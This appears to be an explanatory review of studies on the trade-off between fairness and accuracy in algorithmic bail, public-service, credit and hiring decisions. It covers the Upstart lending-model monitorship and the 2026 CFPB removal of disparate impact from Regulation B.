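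To prevent as much violent crime as possible, a court would detain everyone above a single risk threshold. This would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, the rates would be 32% and 14%. The table shows the trade-offs of closing each gap, and of a weaker requirement to equalize detention rates only among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions.

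| Detention rates must be equal among | Gap under a single threshold | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 22 points | 17% | 9% |
| Defendants who would not reoffend | 18 points | 14% | 7% |
| Defendants with similar prior convictions | Not reported | 10% | 4% |

Under either of the first two requirements, violent crime by released defendants rises by about 0.4% for each point the gap narrows. Because the number of detainees is fixed, the court releases a higher-risk person for each lower-risk person it detains in their place.

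As with cut-offs in lending, setting a separate risk threshold for each race equalises detention rates with the least loss of utility. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that separate thresholds are also best for the second requirement.

Their estimates deliberately leave out long-term effects. They also depend on arrests, which may not reflect offending equally well in both groups.

### Public services with limited places

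*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found almost no loss of accuracy from improving fairness in four settings where an organisation can act on only a limited number of cases. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The other settings were housing inspections in San Jose, support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and a hypothetical scheme to help US teachers whose crowdfunding projects might fail.

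Fairness here meant equal opportunity, so each programme had to reach the same share of cases in need in every group. At first, the models in the jail programme reached a 50% larger share of white people in need than of others in need. In the student programme, the disparity between over-age students and the rest was as high as 250%.

The researchers kept the total number of places fixed, chose a separate cut-off for each group using one cohort, and tested the cut-offs on a later cohort. This greatly reduced the disparities. Precision, the share of selected cases that turned out to be in need, changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any setting, which in Johnson County is at most 5 of the 500 people.

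The results come from only a few settings, so such small losses may not be typical, and the student programme had too few cohorts to estimate the original disparity precisely. The tests also measure only who would have received help in one round, and Rodolfa and colleagues leave effects on longer-term outcomes to future work.

### Profit on seven credit datasets

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, tested eight fairness methods on seven real credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 records each. The protected group was applicants under 25, so the results may not carry over to race or sex. The fairness gap was the average of two differences in approval rates between the age groups, one among people who repaid and the other among people who defaulted.

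The table shows the average change from a model with no fairness requirement. The last column is the loss of profit divided by the reduction in the gap.

| Method | How it works | Profit | Gap | Profit lost per 1% of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Reweights the training data | −23.0% | −61.2% | 0.38% |
| Reject option classification | Decides uncertain cases by group | −30.7% | −74.6% | 0.41% |
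| Prejudice remover | Penalises unfairness in training | −4.3% | −9.4% | 0.45% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters the training data | −10.6% | −4.5% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains against a model that guesses the group | −13.9% | −3.0% | 4.7% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Adds a constraint in training | −7.3% | +20.9% | Gap widened |
| Platt scaling | Recalibrates scores within each group | −27.0% | +108.5% | Gap widened |
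| Equalised odds processor | Adjusts decisions to equalise error rates | −59.7% | +11.1% | Gap widened |

The first three methods lost similar amounts of profit for each 1% of the gap they closed. Prejudice remover lost much less profit than reject option classification mainly because it closed much less of the gap. The other methods lost profit with little or no gain in fairness. The equalised odds processor even widened the gap it was meant to close, so its 60% profit loss reflects how badly the method worked rather than an unavoidable cost of fairness.

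Kozodoi and colleagues also looked for the best compromises across all the methods. Bringing the gap below 0.2 cost 4.9% of profit on average, while removing it completely cost more than 35%. They conclude that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level fairly cheaply. But a gap of 0.2 is large, since it would let a lender approve 80% of the older applicants who would repay and only 60% of the younger ones.

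The profits are calculated from real repayment records but depend on assumptions. A repaid loan earns 26.6% of the sum lent, and a default costs nearly the same, 27.5% on average. In the simulations based on FICO scores, a default cost four to ten times what a repaid loan earned. The profit formula also deducts the interest lost by refusing people who would have repaid, which a lender's accounts would not show. The percentages might be quite different for a lender with other margins.

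### The dispute over Upstart's model

Upstart is a US platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, which banks and investors fund. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center objected to its use of applicants' education data. The three agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares approval rates between groups. If a protected group's rate is less than 90% of the comparison group's, the monitor looks for a less discriminatory model. Black applicants fell below that line. The monitor's team retrained the model many times with different variables and settings, and focused on two alternatives:

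| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Approval rate of Black applicants relative to white applicants | Higher | At least 90% |

Upstart would earn more under either model because it receives a fee for each loan a borrower accepts, while its partners would bear the expected loss. The cost of fairness therefore depends on whose utility the calculation includes.

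These loss estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right. The monitor's tests suggested that the model overpredicts default, so the true losses may be smaller. The public report omits the exact approval ratios, so readers can't calculate the profit lost for each point gained. Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor didn't recommend adopting either alternative.

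Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a less discriminatory model may lose. The monitor estimated the existing model's average error from five subsets of the data and found a standard error of 10 points. It would accept a fairer model if its average error was no more than 10 points higher, a limit that Model 2 meets but Model 4 does not. Upstart instead compares the existing and fairer models on the same subsets and checks whether one is consistently less accurate.

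Suppose the existing model's error on five subsets is 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130, and the fairer model's error is 5 points higher on each. The existing model averages 110, with a standard error of about 7. The fairer model averages 115, which is within one standard error, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart would reject it because its error is higher on every subset.

Upstart's test is better at showing which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor's range doesn't measure that directly either, since using 15 subsets instead of five would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5 without changing the amount of money at stake. A limit on expected lost profit would be a more direct measure, but it would depend on the disputed predictions.

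The monitor also checked whether a difference in accuracy lasts. It trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other model's on separate loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. However, the team had used data up to 2021 to choose the fairer model's variables, so the 2019 loans were not a fully independent test.

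Relman Colfax, the monitor, warns in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that lenders may rarely adopt a fairer model if it must be exactly as accurate as the existing one, because developers have already optimised the existing model for their chosen measure. Upstart objected that the monitor's standard would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. It proposed its own way to reduce disparities, but the monitor didn't validate the results. Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations by the time of the report.

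### Hiring people to learn about them

A hiring algorithm may be able to improve on human decisions in both fairness and utility. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large US company between 2016 and 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired only 10% of the people they interviewed.

The study compares the recruiters with two algorithms. A supervised model picks the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. An exploring model, like L-UCBFair, adds a bonus to each estimate for its uncertainty. Suppose one applicant's estimated chance is 30%, give or take 5 points, and another's is 28%, give or take 15. The supervised model ranks the first applicant higher, but the exploring model ranks the second higher because that applicant's chance could be as high as 43%.

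| Who selects | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model more than doubles both figures compared with the recruiters, but it yields 16% fewer hires per interview than the supervised model. Its greater diversity therefore involves a trade-off only if it replaces the supervised model rather than the recruiters.

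Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants, and the exploring model would interview them at about twice the rate of everyone else, so it doesn't produce demographic parity. The model has no diversity target, and a version without access to race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

The company's records don't show whether people it never interviewed would have been hired, so the researchers estimated this from similar applicants. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted good candidates in ways the data don't capture. But applicants were assigned to recruiters at random, and those selected by strict recruiters did no better than those selected by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had little such insight.

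"Quality" here means meeting the company's hiring standards and accepting its offer, so any bias in the interviews would affect the results. The models update as new outcomes arrive, but only for applicants the company actually interviewed. In an extension, Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' quality over time and found that models that explore learned about these changes more effectively. The hiring decisions didn't cause the changes, so the extension doesn't test long-term fairness.

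### Why some costs are steep and others negligible

| Study | Compared with | Gain in fairness | Cost | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Safest rule | Equal detention rates | 9% more violent crime | One |
| Rodolfa and colleagues | Models chosen for precision | Nearly equal opportunity | Under 1 point of precision | One, repeated for new cohorts |
| Kozodoi and colleagues | Most profitable model | Gap below 0.2 | 4.9% of profit | One |
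| Kozodoi and colleagues | Most profitable model | No gap | Over 35% of profit | One |
| Relman Colfax, Model 2 | Upstart's existing model | Higher relative approval rate for Black applicants | 3.6% of partners' profit | One |
| Li and colleagues | Recruiters | Larger Black and Hispanic share | None | Many |
| Li and colleagues | Supervised model | Larger Black and Hispanic share | 16% fewer hires per interview | Many |

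When the number of places is fixed, the loss of precision is:

loss = share of places that change hands × difference in success rate between those who lose places and those who gain them

If 10% of places go to different people, the loss of precision depends on the gap in success rates between those who lose places and those who replace them. If the rates are 45% and 43%, precision falls by only 0.2 percentage points. If they are 45% and 25%, it falls by 2 points.

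The more groups differ in risk, the more decisions have to change to equalize their rates. In Broward County, the safest rule detains black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants, so equal rates require replacing about one detainee in six. Rates can still differ when groups have the same average risk. If one group has more people at very high risk and more at very low risk, a high threshold will detain a larger share of that group.

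Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that making a programme fairer may reduce precision little when it can help only the neediest cases, because many people on both sides of the cut-off have high needs and can be exchanged with little harm. The student programme had places for about 3% of students, whereas the bail rules detained 30% of defendants. But fairness didn't reduce precision in the jail programme at any number of places the researchers tried, so limited capacity may not be the main explanation. The researchers also suggest that fairness would reduce precision more if a model predicted need much less accurately for one group than for another.

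The size of the trade-off also depends on how fairness and utility are measured. In Broward County, the estimated increase in crime ranges from 4% to 9% depending on the definition of fairness. A 1-point loss of precision isn't comparable with a 1% loss of profit, because precision weights every wrong selection equally. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that fair lending law should look beyond equal outcomes to how accurately lenders predict creditworthiness for each group. Fairness measured this way may conflict less with profit, since better predictions can help a lender find good borrowers it would otherwise refuse.

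The remaining factor is slack, meaning room for improvement in the original decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare each parity rule with the best rule for their estimated risks, so parity can't improve public safety in their comparison. Human decisions often leave more room. In a Virginia experiment that Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite, randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted guidelines based on a risk assessment tool. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and those released were less risky on average than those released elsewhere. A court starting from ordinary human decisions might therefore be able to impose some parity and still improve public safety, although the experiment didn't test this.

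### What happens after a temporary rule ends

None of these studies measures how a fairness requirement changes people over several years. The nearest evidence is about hiring decisions made by people. Li and colleagues cite Miller's (2017) study of affirmative action at US federal contractors as showing that temporary policies can produce lasting gains in minority representation. They cite a similar finding by Whatley (1990) on the racial integration of firms after the First World War.

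Lasting gains in representation are consistent with Hu and Chen's model, in which a temporary hiring rule leads workers to invest more in education, but also with employers learning that they had underestimated minority applicants. A learning algorithm might achieve the same effect by exploring if employers learned, but it would have to influence people's choices outside the firm if workers changed. The gains alone don't show which explanation is right or what the policy cost employers.

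### Which trade-offs the law allows

The fair rule that loses the least utility is often one that a lender can't legally use. According to Relman Colfax, US lending law generally forbids using a protected characteristic, or a close proxy for it, as a variable in a credit model. Separate cut-offs by race are therefore very risky for a lender, even though they achieved parity with the least loss of utility in the bail study. Reject option classification raises the same problem, because it decides uncertain cases by group. Upstart's monitor instead looked for models that produced smaller disparities without using race.

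The legal reason for that search was disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. A lender could defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would also meet that need. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* (2026), the rules implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included this test since 1977.

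In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The rule also limits programmes that offer credit to disadvantaged groups, prohibiting or restricting targeting by characteristics such as race, sex or religion (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*).

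Fair housing groups and two companies have challenged the revised rule in court, but it applies for now. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the challengers didn't ask for a preliminary injunction to suspend it, and that the parties have until 12 January 2027 to file their arguments.

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgage lending, and some states, including New Jersey, recognise it in their own laws. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the change mainly affects credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. Personal-loan lenders therefore face less federal legal pressure to adopt a model like Model 2, though state law may still provide some. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* describes a settlement with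 a lender that had allegedly failed to test its AI models for disparate impact.

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 still bans both direct and indirect discrimination in services offered to the public. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage without objective justification. A 2004 directive sets similar rules for sex. A lender in the EU may therefore have to justify a group-blind model that produces unequal results, but it can't assume that the law lets it correct them with separate cut-offs for each group. Both directives let member states adopt positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but this doesn't generally permit lenders to treat applicants differently by race or sex.
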